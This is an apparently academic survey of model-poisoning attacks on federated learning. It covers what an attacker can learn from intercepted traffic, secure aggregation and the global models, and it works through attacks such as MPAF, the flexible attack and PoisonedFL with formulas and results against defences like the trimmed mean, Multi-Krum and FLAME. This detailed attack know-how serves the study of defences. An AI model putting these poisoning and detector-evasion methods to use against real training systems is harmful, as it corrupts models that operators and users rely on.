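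An attacker who can read updates in transit needs only a sample of them to estimate the means and standard deviations that LIE uses. With 16 intercepted updates, the estimated mean is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation. The sample has to be representative, however, and with non-IID data the clients within reach of one Wi-Fi router may not be.

It also matters little to a poisoner whether clients upload whole models or only the changes. A malicious client has the current global model, so it can subtract that from an overheard model to get the update. *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) analyses an outsider who wants to steal the model and intercepts each upload with some probability. Uploading whole models does help this outsider, because a model intercepted late in training is close to the final one.

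Someone who watches encrypted traffic can learn what type of model a client is training, but can't read its updates. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded the Wi-Fi traffic of a federation with three clients, as a compromised router could. They could see each packet's size, direction and timing, and each device's hardware address. From four to five minutes of traffic, they could tell whether a client was training a convolutional network, usually used for images, or a recurrent one, used for sequences. Their classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of over 98% when it was given all the model types in advance, and up to 91% when unknown types could occur.

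A malicious client gains nothing from this, since the server already sends it the model. The hardware addresses are more useful to it because they show which devices are taking part, which weakens the premise that clients are unknown to one another. This works only if the devices do not randomise their addresses, as Shuvo and colleagues assume. They also show that such an observer can slow training by throttling the network at well-chosen moments, without any poisoned update.

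### What the server holds and passes on

TLS protects updates only in transit, so an attacker who breaks into the server can read all of them. But an attacker who controls the server can change the global model directly and doesn't need to poison updates. Seeing the updates helps a poisoner only if they can read data on the server but not change it, for example through a monitoring log, and only while the round is still open.

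Some defences send the updates to other clients. In FedReview, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, the server sends all of a round's updates to randomly chosen clients that did not train in that round. These reviewers test the updates on their own data and rank them, and the server discards the worst-ranked. A malicious reviewer can therefore read every benign update. If 20% of clients are malicious, as Zheng and colleagues assume by default, and the server draws ten reviewers, there is an 89% chance that at least one is malicious. Reviewers see the updates only after the round's uploads are in, so the attacker can use them only in later rounds. Zheng and colleagues mainly evaluate FedReview against an attacker who knows the benign updates, so they already allow for this leak.

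### Secure aggregation

An operator can also prevent even the server from seeing individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for this, designed at Google. A phone's latest update can reveal individual words its owner has typed, but the server needs only the sum of the updates. To protect privacy, each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its update, and the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

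Suppose three clients have updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for one parameter. They write them as the whole numbers 8, 10 and 12 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, which means adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number: 37 for clients 1 and 2, 81 for clients 1 and 3, and 54 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

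$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 8 + 37 + 81 = 126 \equiv 26 \\
y_2 &= 10 - 37 + 54 = 27 \\
y_3 &= 12 - 81 - 54 = -123 \equiv 77
\end{aligned}
$$

The server receives 26, 27 and 77. Their sum is 130, or 30 modulo 100, which is 8 + 10 + 12. The server learns nothing about client 1's update from the 26, because any value could become 26 under some choice of masks.

A real mask has to be as long as the model, so each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed, which both expand into the same list of pseudorandom numbers. Phones usually can't connect to each other directly, so the server relays their key-agreement messages, but it can't work out the seeds from them.

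The scheme described so far gives the wrong sum if a client drops out. If client 1 loses its connection before sending, the server gets 27 + 77 = 104, or 4, instead of 10 + 12 = 22, because nothing cancels the masks 37 and 81. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client split the key used to generate its pairwise masks into shares and distribute them among the clients beforehand. A threshold number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. *LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) gives an example with three clients in which any two shares suffice. With that threshold, clients 2 and 3 would send the server their shares of client 1's key, and the server would recompute 37 and 81 and add them back to get 4 + 118 = 122, or 22.

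Rebuilding a client's pairwise masks can expose its update if the client was only slow. If client 1's 26 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can compute 26 − 118 = −92, which is client 1's update, 8, modulo 100. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and distributes shares of it. With a private mask of 45, client 1 would send 71 instead of 26, and removing the pairwise masks would leave 53, which doesn't reveal the update. For each client, the server may ask the others for shares of the private mask if the client's update arrived, or of the pairwise key if it didn't. Honest clients never reveal both for the same client.

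A dishonest server could try to get both by telling some clients that client 1 has dropped out and others that it hasn't. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore makes the protection conditional on the server reporting dropouts honestly and consistently. Bonawitz and colleagues have a second version of the protocol for servers that may lie, in which clients sign the list of those whose updates arrived and reveal shares only once enough others have signed the same list. A public register of keys also keeps the server from inventing clients. Many systems simply assume that the server follows the protocol. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), for instance, describes a version for recordings of brain activity that makes this assumption but doesn't trust the server with individual updates.

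The table shows what each party can read when the links are encrypted and the server follows the protocol.

| Party | Without secure aggregation | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Another client | Its own update and the global model | The same |
| Observer of the network | Sizes and times of messages | The same |
| Server | Every update | The sum of the updates |
| Server working with some clients (fewer than the threshold) | Every update | The sum of the remaining clients' updates |

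So secure aggregation takes no information away from a malicious client, which couldn't read the other updates anyway. What the client can infer from the sum through the next global model is a separate matter. Secure aggregation does stop an attacker with read-only access to the server from seeing individual updates. An attacker who knew the sum could use Blanchard and colleagues' formula to control a plain average exactly, but the server can compute the sum only after the masked updates arrive, when it is too late for the attacker to send another update.

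The protocol's overhead is manageable. For 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues report that it requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected. The server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, because every pair shares a mask. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version called SecAgg+ reduces this to roughly $N \log N$ for $N$ clients by having each client share masks with only a few others. The more serious drawback is that the server can't inspect masked updates for signs of poisoning, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out.

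### Training without a server

The premise that updates go only to a server doesn't hold in peer-to-peer training, which has no server. The participants form a network, and each exchanges models directly with its neighbours. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a standard protocol of this kind. In every round a participant trains its model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs, and averages all of them with its own:

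$$\Theta_v^{t+1} = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} \Theta_u^{t+1/2}$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of participant $v$'s neighbours, including $v$ itself, and $\Theta_u^{t+1/2}$ is the model that $u$ has just trained. An attacker in this network receives its neighbours' models as a normal part of the protocol, and encryption doesn't prevent this because the messages are addressed to the attacker. An honest participant also sends its model to a neighbour before it receives one back, so the attacker can read that model before sending its own.

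How much an attacker sees depends on the network. In one network that Pasquini and colleagues test, each of the 36 participants has four neighbours, so an attacker sees four of the 35 other models. If everyone is connected to everyone, the attacker sees all the models, and the full-knowledge assumption is correct. Participants can usually choose their own neighbours, so an attacker can connect to a chosen victim. If it also connects to all the victim's neighbours, it can compute the average from which the victim started the round. It can then subtract this average from the model the victim sends to get the victim's exact update.

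Pasquini and colleagues mainly study privacy. They find that, until the participants' models converge to the same values, an attacker can tell more reliably than a client in federated learning which examples a neighbour trained on. They also report that an active attacker can take full control of an honest participant's model. This fits Blanchard and colleagues' formula, since the victim takes a plain average and the attacker can know all its other inputs.

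However, the attacker's influence weakens with distance. In a chain of five participants, the model from one end first reaches the other with a weight of 1/54, because each participant that receives it averages it with other models. In federated learning, every update enters the global model directly. A peer-to-peer attacker sees more than a malicious client does, but it has less effect on distant participants unless the network is densely connected.

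### Attacks built on overheard updates

A few attacks assume an attacker who has no data but can overhear the benign clients. The best developed comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*. Their attacker is a registered client with a radio, close enough to the other devices to pick up the models they upload. It looks for a malicious model $w_a$ that solves

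$$\max_{w_a} F(w_g^a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(w_a, w_g^a) \le d_T$$

where $w_g^a$ is the global model under attack, $F$ its training loss (its error on the training data), $d$ the ordinary straight-line distance and $d_T$ a limit meant to keep the malicious model from standing out.

The attacker first measures how similar each pair of overheard models is and treats the result as a graph, with the models as its nodes. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and reconstructs it, then produces an altered pattern of similarities. If the rows of a matrix $\mathcal{F}$ are the models, the attacker computes

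$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \hat{B} B^{-1} \mathcal{F}$$

where $B$ is a matrix derived from the original pattern and $\hat{B}$ one derived from the altered pattern. It sends one row of $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ to the server. Each row is a weighted mixture of the rows of $\mathcal{F}$, so the malicious model consists largely of genuine material, which is meant to make it hard to detect. (The loss $F$ is defined on data that the attacker doesn't have, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how the attacker evaluates it.)

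The attack mixes other clients' models, so the attacker needs their actual parameters, and it has to overhear them, train its autoencoder and upload the result within one round. An attacker near the devices receives only the radio signal. If the clients use TLS, that signal carries ciphertext, and the ciphertexts of two similar models are no more alike than those of two unrelated ones, so the attacker could not even measure how similar the models are. Li and colleagues mention that the models might travel over TLS, but reply that cryptography prevents eavesdropping only "to some extent", citing work on deciphering encrypted information. For their attack to work, the attacker would have to decrypt the traffic of many clients in every round, and the ability to do that to properly configured TLS would threaten far more than a shared model.

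The experiments don't test how often an attacker could overhear other devices' models. Li and colleagues ran them on a single workstation, with simple classifiers (support vector machines) and, in the main comparison, five benign devices and one attacker. Without an attack, accuracy quickly rose to 96%. Under attack on MNIST, one device's accuracy fell from 75% to 55% and another's from 92% to 59%. On Fashion-MNIST, two devices lost 37% and 24%, while two others improved slightly. These results suggest that an attacker can use overheard models in place of data in a very small federation where one participant in six is malicious.

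*Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the attack, in which the attacker also chooses which of the overheard models to use. The attacker still needs the local models from the current round and the global model from the previous one.

### Full knowledge as a worst case

Full knowledge is still a reasonable assumption for testing defences. An attacker who sees everything can send any update that a less informed one could, so a defence that withstands the fully informed attacker also withstands the less informed one, if both control the same number of clients. The designer of the defence also doesn't have to guess how carefully each operator will set up its encryption. Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, and they choose a strong attacker for this reason.

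But the argument covers only defences that withstand *everything* such an attacker might do. A proof can establish this within its assumptions, but an experiment covers only the attacks it includes, and an attack that uses full knowledge may still be weak. Zheng and colleagues found that Min-Max did little harm even to a plain average when each client trained for five passes over its data per round. They tested the version in which each malicious client sends the mean benign update multiplied by $-\lambda$. On Purchase, the rule for keeping malicious updates within the benign distances kept $\lambda$ between −1 and 2. With 20% malicious clients, the average update is then $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$ times the benign mean, or at least 0.4 times, so training slows down but still moves in the right direction. When they dropped the distance rule and chose a larger $\lambda$ themselves, accuracy fell substantially,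 even with robust aggregation.

A defence tested only against this version of Min-Max would have wrongly appeared safe. Tests of a defence should therefore include both attacks that use full knowledge and attacks that use little, such as the crude ones that did well in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

Assuming that the attacker sees every benign update is much less useful for estimating how much damage to expect. The heavy losses in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 comparison came from an attacker with this access, which an attacker normally wouldn't have in a federation with a server and working encryption. An operator needs a realistic estimate because robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks, and whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what an attacker with ordinary access could do.

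## What the global model alone reveals

An attacker with ordinary access receives the global model in every round in which the server selects one of its clients. Even if it has no data and sees nobody else's update, it can save these models and compare them. The server makes each new model by adding the aggregated update $G_t$ to the previous one, so the attacker can recover that update by subtraction:

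$$G_t = w_{t+1} - w_t$$

An attacker can compare each new global model with the previous one to learn how the clients as a whole moved every parameter in the last round. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the server has to send out the new model for training to continue. Some servers multiply the aggregate by a global learning rate before adding it to the model, and an attacker who doesn't know the rate learns the aggregate's direction but not its size.

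### What members of a small group can infer

A participant also knows what it sent itself. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), a study of privacy, points out that a participant can subtract its own contribution from the change in the model, which leaves the combined contribution of everyone else. Suppose $n$ clients send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and the server takes a plain average with equal weights, so that $G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j u_j$. Client $i$ multiplies the aggregate by $n$ and subtracts its own update:

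$$\sum_{j \neq i} u_j = nG - u_i$$

Suppose one of five clients sent 0.5 for some parameter and then sees that the average was 0.9. The other four must have sent 5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 4.0 in total, or 1.0 on average. The client can't tell how the 4.0 divides among them. All four may have sent 1.0, or three may have sent 8 and the fourth −20. LIE and Min-Max require both the mean and the spread, and the client knows only the mean.

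With two clients, the formula becomes $u_2 = 2G - u_1$, which gives the other client's update exactly. If two hospitals train a model together by plain averaging, each can compute the other's update after every round, even if they use secure aggregation. The same is true in a larger group if an attacker controls every client but one.

The attacker has to know $n$ and, under FedAvg, the weights, which depend on how many examples each of the other participants reported. Members of a small consortium may well know these figures, but an attacker who controls a phone doesn't.

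The sum of participants' updates may reveal information about their data even if nobody can separate it into individual updates. A language model stores a row of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and training changes only the rows of words that occur in the training text. The combined update therefore shows which words the other participants used, although *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* notes that an observer may be unable to trace them to a particular participant.

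### Why the subtraction often fails

The attacker can compute $G_t$ only when it receives $w_{t+1}$, too late to use it in crafting a poisoned update for round $t$. It can use $G_t$ as an estimate of $G_{t+1}$, which works if honest updates change little from round to round.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) tried this for a targeted attack. If the malicious client has missed some rounds, it estimates the other clients' contribution per round by taking the total change in the global model since it last took part, subtracting its own contribution and dividing by the number of rounds. Suppose it took part in round 10 and the server selects it again in round 14. If a parameter has risen by 3.6 in between, and the client itself contributed 0.1 of that, it estimates that the others contribute 0.875 per round. In the experiment, one of ten clients tried to make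 a model of clothing images misclassify a chosen picture. With the stealthier of two methods, the model's confidence in the wrong label in round 3 was 0.89 with the estimate and 0.34 without it. Without the estimate, confidence reached 0.88 one round later.

Subtraction does not reliably recover the sum of the other clients' updates when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. Suppose the server in the five-client example takes the median, and the median is 0.9. The other four clients may have sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 3.8, or 0.6, 0.9, 2.0 and 3.0, which add up to 6.5. The formula gives 4.0 in both cases. Subtraction also fails under Krum, but Krum applies a single client's update unchanged, so every client can read that update from the change in the global model, though not whose it is.

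Client sampling causes a different problem. Each round's aggregate covers a new random subset of clients, and the attacker doesn't know which. Separating these aggregates into individual updates takes observations from many rounds. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) studies a server that tries to do this, and assumes that the server can keep the global model fixed across rounds, which an ordinary client can't do.

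So in a large federation the attacker has only an out-of-date total of participants' updates. The attacks below either use it as a rough guide to how honest training is progressing or don't use it at all.

### Noise, reversal and a bad model to aim at

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) considers an attacker whose clients are all fake and who knows only the global models. It argues that emulating phones on a computer is cheap, while *XFED* objects that fake clients would have to pass the operator's checks. *MPAF* compares three attacks, each of which multiplies a direction by a large factor $\lambda$.

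In the random attack, a fake client sends $-\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In the history attack, it assumes that honest training will go on as in the last round and sends the opposite, $-\lambda(w_t - w_{t-1})$. The third attack, MPAF, aims at a bad model. The attacker picks a base model $w'$ with low accuracy, for instance one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

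$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

which points from the current global model to the base model.

Against plain averaging, all three attacks reduced the global model to guessing, even with only one fake client for every hundred genuine ones. This is expected given the size of the updates, as Cao and Gong set $\lambda$ to a million. MPAF overshoots the base model $w'$. With 1,000 genuine clients, 100 fake ones and the global learning rate of 0.01 used for MNIST, the fake clients move the global model about 909 times its distance from $w'$, so it ends up about 908 times that distance on the other side.

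Making the fake updates larger no longer helps against the trimmed mean. Suppose the server trims 100 values at each end, and the 100 fake clients all send values below the rest. If the genuine values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of the remaining 900 is about 0.2σ lower than it would be without the attack, however low the fake values are. This fits Cao and Gong's results, in which the damage grew with $\lambda$ at first but hardly changed once $\lambda$ was above about 1.

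The damage then depends on whether the shifts of 0.2σ add up over many rounds, and in the random attack they don't. If each fake client draws its own noise, about half the false values for a parameter are too high and half too low, and trimming removes both kinds. If all the fake clients send the same noise, they shift the parameter in a new random direction each round. After a hundred rounds, these shifts typically total 2σ, compared with 20σ if they all pointed the same way.

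The history attack can cancel itself out, because the last aggregate includes the attack's effect. Suppose the honest updates for a parameter average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The attacker pushes down by 0.2, so the aggregate is −0.1. In the next round, the attacker sees that the parameter fell, assumes the honest updates pushed it down, and pushes up by 0.2, which gives an aggregate of 0.3. The pushes keep alternating, so the parameter rises by 0.1 per round on average, as it would have without an attack. The history attack slows training only where the honest update is larger than the push. MPAF avoids this because $w'$ stays the same, so it pushes a parameter in one direction until the parameter passes its value in $w'$.

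Cao and Gong tested the attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Purchase, and averaged each result over 20 runs. By default there were 1,000 genuine clients and 100 fake ones, and all of them took part in every round. The server knew how many clients were fake and trimmed accordingly. On Purchase with the trimmed mean, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32% (they appear to mean percentage points), while the random and history attacks lowered it by at most 4%. With 250 fake clients, MPAF lowered it by 49%. Selecting as few as 1% of clients per round made little difference.

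The paper also tests shortening every update above a certain length before applying the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, the model reached 85% accuracy without an attack or a length limit. With the best limit, it reached 68% under attack. Stricter limits narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mainly because they also shortened the genuine updates and made both models worse.

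MPAF is much less effective against rules that reject whole updates, because an update a million times longer than the others is easy to reject. Cao and Gong did not test such rules.

### Predicting the next global model

An attacker can also use the past models to predict where honest training would go next, and then craft an update close to the prediction. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, do this with exponential smoothing, a standard method for forecasting time series. The attacker keeps two running averages of each parameter,

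$$s^{(1)}_t = \alpha w_t + (1-\alpha)\,s^{(1)}_{t-1}, \qquad s^{(2)}_t = \alpha s^{(1)}_t + (1-\alpha)\,s^{(2)}_{t-1}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and predicts

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \frac{2-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,s^{(1)}_t - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,s^{(2)}_t$$

If a parameter has long been rising by 0.1 per round, the forecast is a rise of another 0.1.

The attacker then retrains the predicted model to be inaccurate while changing it as little as possible. It keeps the resulting update no further from the predicted one than the furthest update that the compromised clients compute honestly. Both steps need the compromised clients' data, so this attack, called the flexible attack, can't be carried out with the global model alone. The paper that introduces it leaves a version without data to future work.

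With 20% malicious clients, a CIFAR-10 model using the trimmed mean lost 58% of its accuracy to the flexible attack. It lost 53% to Min-Max and 38% to MPAF, which also had no access to benign updates. Under the median, however, Min-Sum was stronger than the flexible attack, with a loss of 57% compared with 51%. Losses on MNIST were much smaller, at 6% with the median. The forecast was most useful when the attacker controlled few clients, because the average of a few honestly computed updates is a poor estimate of the aggregate. All the attacks were weaker when the server sampled clients at random.

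Forecasting the next model also gives the attacker some control over how much damage the attack does. Blanchard and colleagues' formula for steering a plain average requires the other clients' updates, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues used the forecast instead. They tried to lower accuracy by 2.5, 5 or 10 points under nine aggregation rules, and came within one point of the target in 22 of the 27 cases. An attacker could use this method to keep the drop in accuracy small enough for the operator to overlook.

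*XFED* describes a later attack with similar requirements. Each compromised client computes an honest update from its own data and adds a harmful perturbation, using the global models it has received to set the perturbation's size. The malicious clients don't need to communicate with one another.

### How earlier attacks cancel themselves

Cao and Gong only suspected that attacks cancel out between rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong measured this cancellation in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024, presented at CVPR 2025) and designed an attack, PoisonedFL, to avoid it.

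The flipping rate is the share of entries in a malicious update that change sign from one round to the next. An entry that flips pushes its parameter in opposite directions in those two rounds. Random signs would give a rate of 50%. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, MPAF's flipping rate was always above 35%.

The attacker in the Fang attack could see every selected client's genuine model. The attack had a rate of about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, while the global model's error was high. Later the rate rose above 40%, and the model recovered and ended up accurate. If the experiment had stopped after a few hundred rounds, the attack would have looked successful. The amount of noise in the honest updates may also matter, since each genuine client in this test had only about 50 training examples.

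The Fang attack pushes against the direction of honest training, so if its signs keep flipping, the honest direction must be changing nearly as often. Late in training, then, the last aggregate was a poor guide to the direction of the next one, at least in this set-up. Cao and Gong based the history attack on the opposite assumption, that successive aggregates differ little near convergence.

### PoisonedFL step by step

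Before a PoisonedFL attack starts, the attacker draws a random sign vector $s$, with +1 and −1 equally likely for each parameter, and keeps it for the whole of training. The attacker then tries to move the model as far as possible in that direction, without first finding out which directions are harmful. A trained model works because its parameters fit together, so moving it a long way in almost any direction ruins it. Xie and colleagues checked this by adding increasing amounts of noise along a random direction to an accurate model. They also ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with six different sign vectors. Against three defences, the choice of vector changed the error rate by at most about six percentage points.

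In round $t$ every fake client sends the same update,

$$m_t = \lambda_t\, v_t \odot s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $v_t$ is a vector of non-negative magnitudes with length 1, and $\lambda_t$ sets the overall length. The attacker derives both from the global models.

For the magnitudes, it tries to imitate the genuine clients. The last aggregate $G_{t-1}$ mixes genuine updates with whatever part of the malicious ones got through. The attacker can't tell how large that part was, so it scales its own last update to the length of the aggregate, subtracts it and ignores the signs of the result:

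$$v_t = \frac{\big|\,G_{t-1} - r\,m_{t-1}\big|}{\big\lVert G_{t-1} - r\,m_{t-1}\big\rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert G_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert m_{t-1}\rVert}$$

In a two-parameter model with $s = (+1, +1)$, suppose the fake clients last sent (0.8, 0.6) and the aggregate was (0.3, −0.4). The malicious update has length 1 and the aggregate has length 0.5, so the attacker halves the malicious update to (0.4, 0.3). Subtracting this from the aggregate leaves (−0.1, −0.7), and dividing the absolute values by their length gives magnitudes of about (0.14, 0.99). The next malicious update therefore acts mostly on the second parameter, which last moved opposite to the direction the attacker wanted.

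The overall length follows the length of the last aggregate:

$$\lambda_t = c_t\,\lVert G_{t-1}\rVert$$

The idea is that a large aggregate will not stand out at the server if the previous one was of similar size. The factor $c_t$ starts at 8, so the next malicious update in the example is about (0.57, 3.96), with a length of 4.

The server may filter out an update eight times as long as the last aggregate, and it doesn't tell clients whether it accepted their updates. The attacker infers this from the global models by taking the total change over the last 50 rounds and counting the parameters that moved in the direction given by $s$. If the server had filtered out all the malicious updates, the change would be independent of $s$, so each parameter would match with probability one half and the count would follow a binomial distribution. This holds even if the parameters move together, because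 the attacker drew the signs independently.

For a model with 10,000 parameters, chance alone would produce 5,000 matches on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.25} = 50$. It would produce more than about 5,116 only 1% of the time. If the attacker counts at least that many, it concludes that the attack is affecting the model and leaves $c_t$ unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5. The test becomes more sensitive as models grow. With a million parameters, a match rate of 50.12% is enough. A positive result therefore shows only that the attack has some effect on the model, which may be far too little to ruin it.

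### PoisonedFL against eight defences

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and added 240 fake ones (20% of the genuine number), so one in six clients was fake. The server selected 10% of all clients in each round. On average, 24 of the 144 selected were fake, so the attacker was practically certain to see every global model. Training ran for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds.

Four of the eight defences were Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, which limits the length of each update. Of the other four, FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from a small reference dataset, and FLAME groups updates by direction and discards suspicious groups. FLCert trains ten models on separate groups of clients and takes a vote among their predictions. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time.

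The table gives error rates in percent. Guessing would give 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on Purchase. The "full-knowledge" column shows the error rate under the most damaging of five attacks (Fang, LIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum and the tailored attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr), all with access to every genuine client's update.

| Rule or defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, best full-knowledge attack | CIFAR-10, MPAF | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
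|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 34.2 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.7 | 99.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 45.0 | 34.8 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 73.6 |
| Median | 34.5 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 53.5 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 8.4 | 53.9 |
| Norm bounding | 35.0 | 62.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.3 | 70.7 |
| FLTrust | 34.8 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 88.8 | 21.5 | 67.3 |
| FLAME | 37.5 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 80.1 | 12.3 | 28.1 |
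| FLCert | 37.9 | 40.0 | 61.6 | 90.0 | 18.3 | 43.6 |
| FLDetector | 34.5 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 99.4 |

On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL did at least as much harm under every defence as attackers who saw everything, even though it used no data and no view of the genuine updates. Across five datasets and eight defences, it was clearly the most damaging attack in 32 of 40 combinations. MPAF had no effect against Multi-Krum, FLTrust or FLAME on CIFAR-10, as expected given how large its updates are.

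PoisonedFL did less damage on Purchase. FLAME held the error to 28%, and under the trimmed mean the Fang attack reached 70%, compared with 54% for PoisonedFL. MPAF raised the trimmed mean's error on Purchase from 8% to 35% in these experiments. Cao and Gong had reported more damage from MPAF with half the share of fake clients, so the training settings matter.

On Purchase, about 32% of PoisonedFL's updates got through Multi-Krum and 44% through FLAME, but the error was far higher under Multi-Krum, another sign that a high pass rate doesn't imply much damage. FLTrust gave the malicious updates an average trust score of 0.008, slightly more than the 0.007 it gave genuine ones. FLDetector classified all the malicious clients as honest, because it looks for inconsistent updates and PoisonedFL's are consistent by design.

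Xie and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The attack worked about as well on IID as on non-IID data, whereas attacks that hide within the spread of the genuine updates have less room when the clients' data are alike. Selecting from 1% to 100% of the clients each round made almost no difference. By contrast, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that Min-Max lost most of its effect when the server drew ten of 50 clients. The number of malicious clients varies a lot in a draw of ten, but stays fairly close to 24 in a draw of 144.

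To test how much the attack depends on the global models, Xie and colleagues replaced its adjustable length with a huge fixed one. The attack worked about as well as before against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which can throw out a whole update. For the median and the trimmed mean, as in the calculation for MPAF, only the side on which the false values lie matters once they are extreme. An attacker therefore needs the sequence of global models to get past defences that reject whole updates, but against the others it could push in a fixed random direction without looking at the global model at all.

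An attacker can also use global models to create a substitute for real training data. Xie and colleagues reconstructed artificial training examples from the first 40 global models, before any attack began, and used them to run the Fang attack. Under the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, the error rose from 15.4% to 25.5%, close to the 28.0% reached when the attack used every genuine client's model. Under the median on MNIST, however, the attack had no effect when it used the artificial data.

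The PoisonedFL paper also tests defences designed against the attack, including detectors that look for clients with constant signs or near-identical updates, and finds that an attacker could adapt to those detectors. The paper acknowledges that the attack is harder to carry out in cross-silo systems, whose members usually have to be verified institutions. Other researchers later tested the attack with different settings and got weaker results.

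Reducing a model to guessing is also easy to notice. An operator who tests the global model now and then would see a 90% error rate long before round 6,000, and could stop training or return to an earlier version. Xie and colleagues expect the operator to eventually abandon such a model, and they count that as a success for the attacker because nobody can then use the service. PoisonedFL therefore suits an attacker who wants to prevent a model from being trained. An attacker who wants a slightly worse model to be deployed unnoticed would need finer control, which the flexible attack gets partly from data.

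## How much task data an attacker needs

An attacker who can't see the benign updates but has data for the task can start from the global model and train as an honest client would. It can repeat this several times with different data, then use the mean and spread of the resulting updates in LIE, Min-Max or the Fang attack in place of those of the benign updates.

Suppose the two malicious clients in the ten-client example hold genuine data. They train honestly and get 0.9 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 1.0 and 0.12 for the benign updates. With LIE and $z = 1$, the attacker then sends 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.90 instead of 0.88. With Min-Max, it goes no lower than 0.9 because its own two updates are only 0.3 apart, whereas the benign updates would have allowed 0.8. Both attacks still lower the mean, because the attacker shifts its update in the right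 direction.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different versions of an attack. Huang and colleagues list LIE as needing the benign clients' updates, while Baruch and colleagues say the malicious clients' own data is enough. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* computes Min-Max from the mean of the malicious clients' own weights. A published result for Min-Max may therefore come from an attacker who saw every client's updates or from one who saw only those of its own clients.

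### How good the estimate is

If honest updates for a parameter vary independently with standard deviation σ, the mean of $c$ of them is typically off by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{c}}$$

A single update has an error of σ, the mean of 20 updates has an error of 0.22σ, and the mean of 100 has an error of 0.1σ. The attacker needs four times as many updates to halve the error.

Whether that is good enough depends on how large the average honest update is compared with the standard deviation, because the attacker mainly needs to know which way honest training is moving each parameter. In the ten-client example, the average is eight times the standard deviation, so a single honest update almost always has the right sign. Late in training, the average might be 0.1 and the standard deviation 1.0. A single update then has the right sign 54% of the time, the mean of 20 updates 67%, and the mean of 100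 updates 84%.

Distances between updates are much easier to estimate than their mean. In the earlier example with a million parameters, any two honest updates are about equally far apart, so an attacker with two of its own knows roughly how far apart the benign ones are. But the mean of those two updates is about 707σ from the true mean. With little data, an attacker can therefore learn how large a deviation would look normal, but not which deviation would do the most harm.

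Non-IID data cause an error that more data may not remove. Suppose all the attacker's data come from one source, whose average update differs from the federation's by $b$. If the attacker averages $n$ independent updates from this source, each with standard deviation $s$, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If a hospital's patients move a parameter by −0.2 on average, while the average over all hospitals is +0.1, then $b = -0.3$. With $s = 1.0$, the typical error is 0.44 after ten updates, 0.32 after a hundred and 0.30 after ten thousand. More records from the same hospital only make the attacker more confident that the parameter is falling, although it is rising across all hospitals on average.

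Data from other hospitals would help. If the attacker holds data from $c$ randomly chosen clients, their biases partly cancel, and the average bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{c}$. But an attacker may not be able to choose clients at random. If it can take over only phones of one model, or only devices in one country, the bias those clients share remains.

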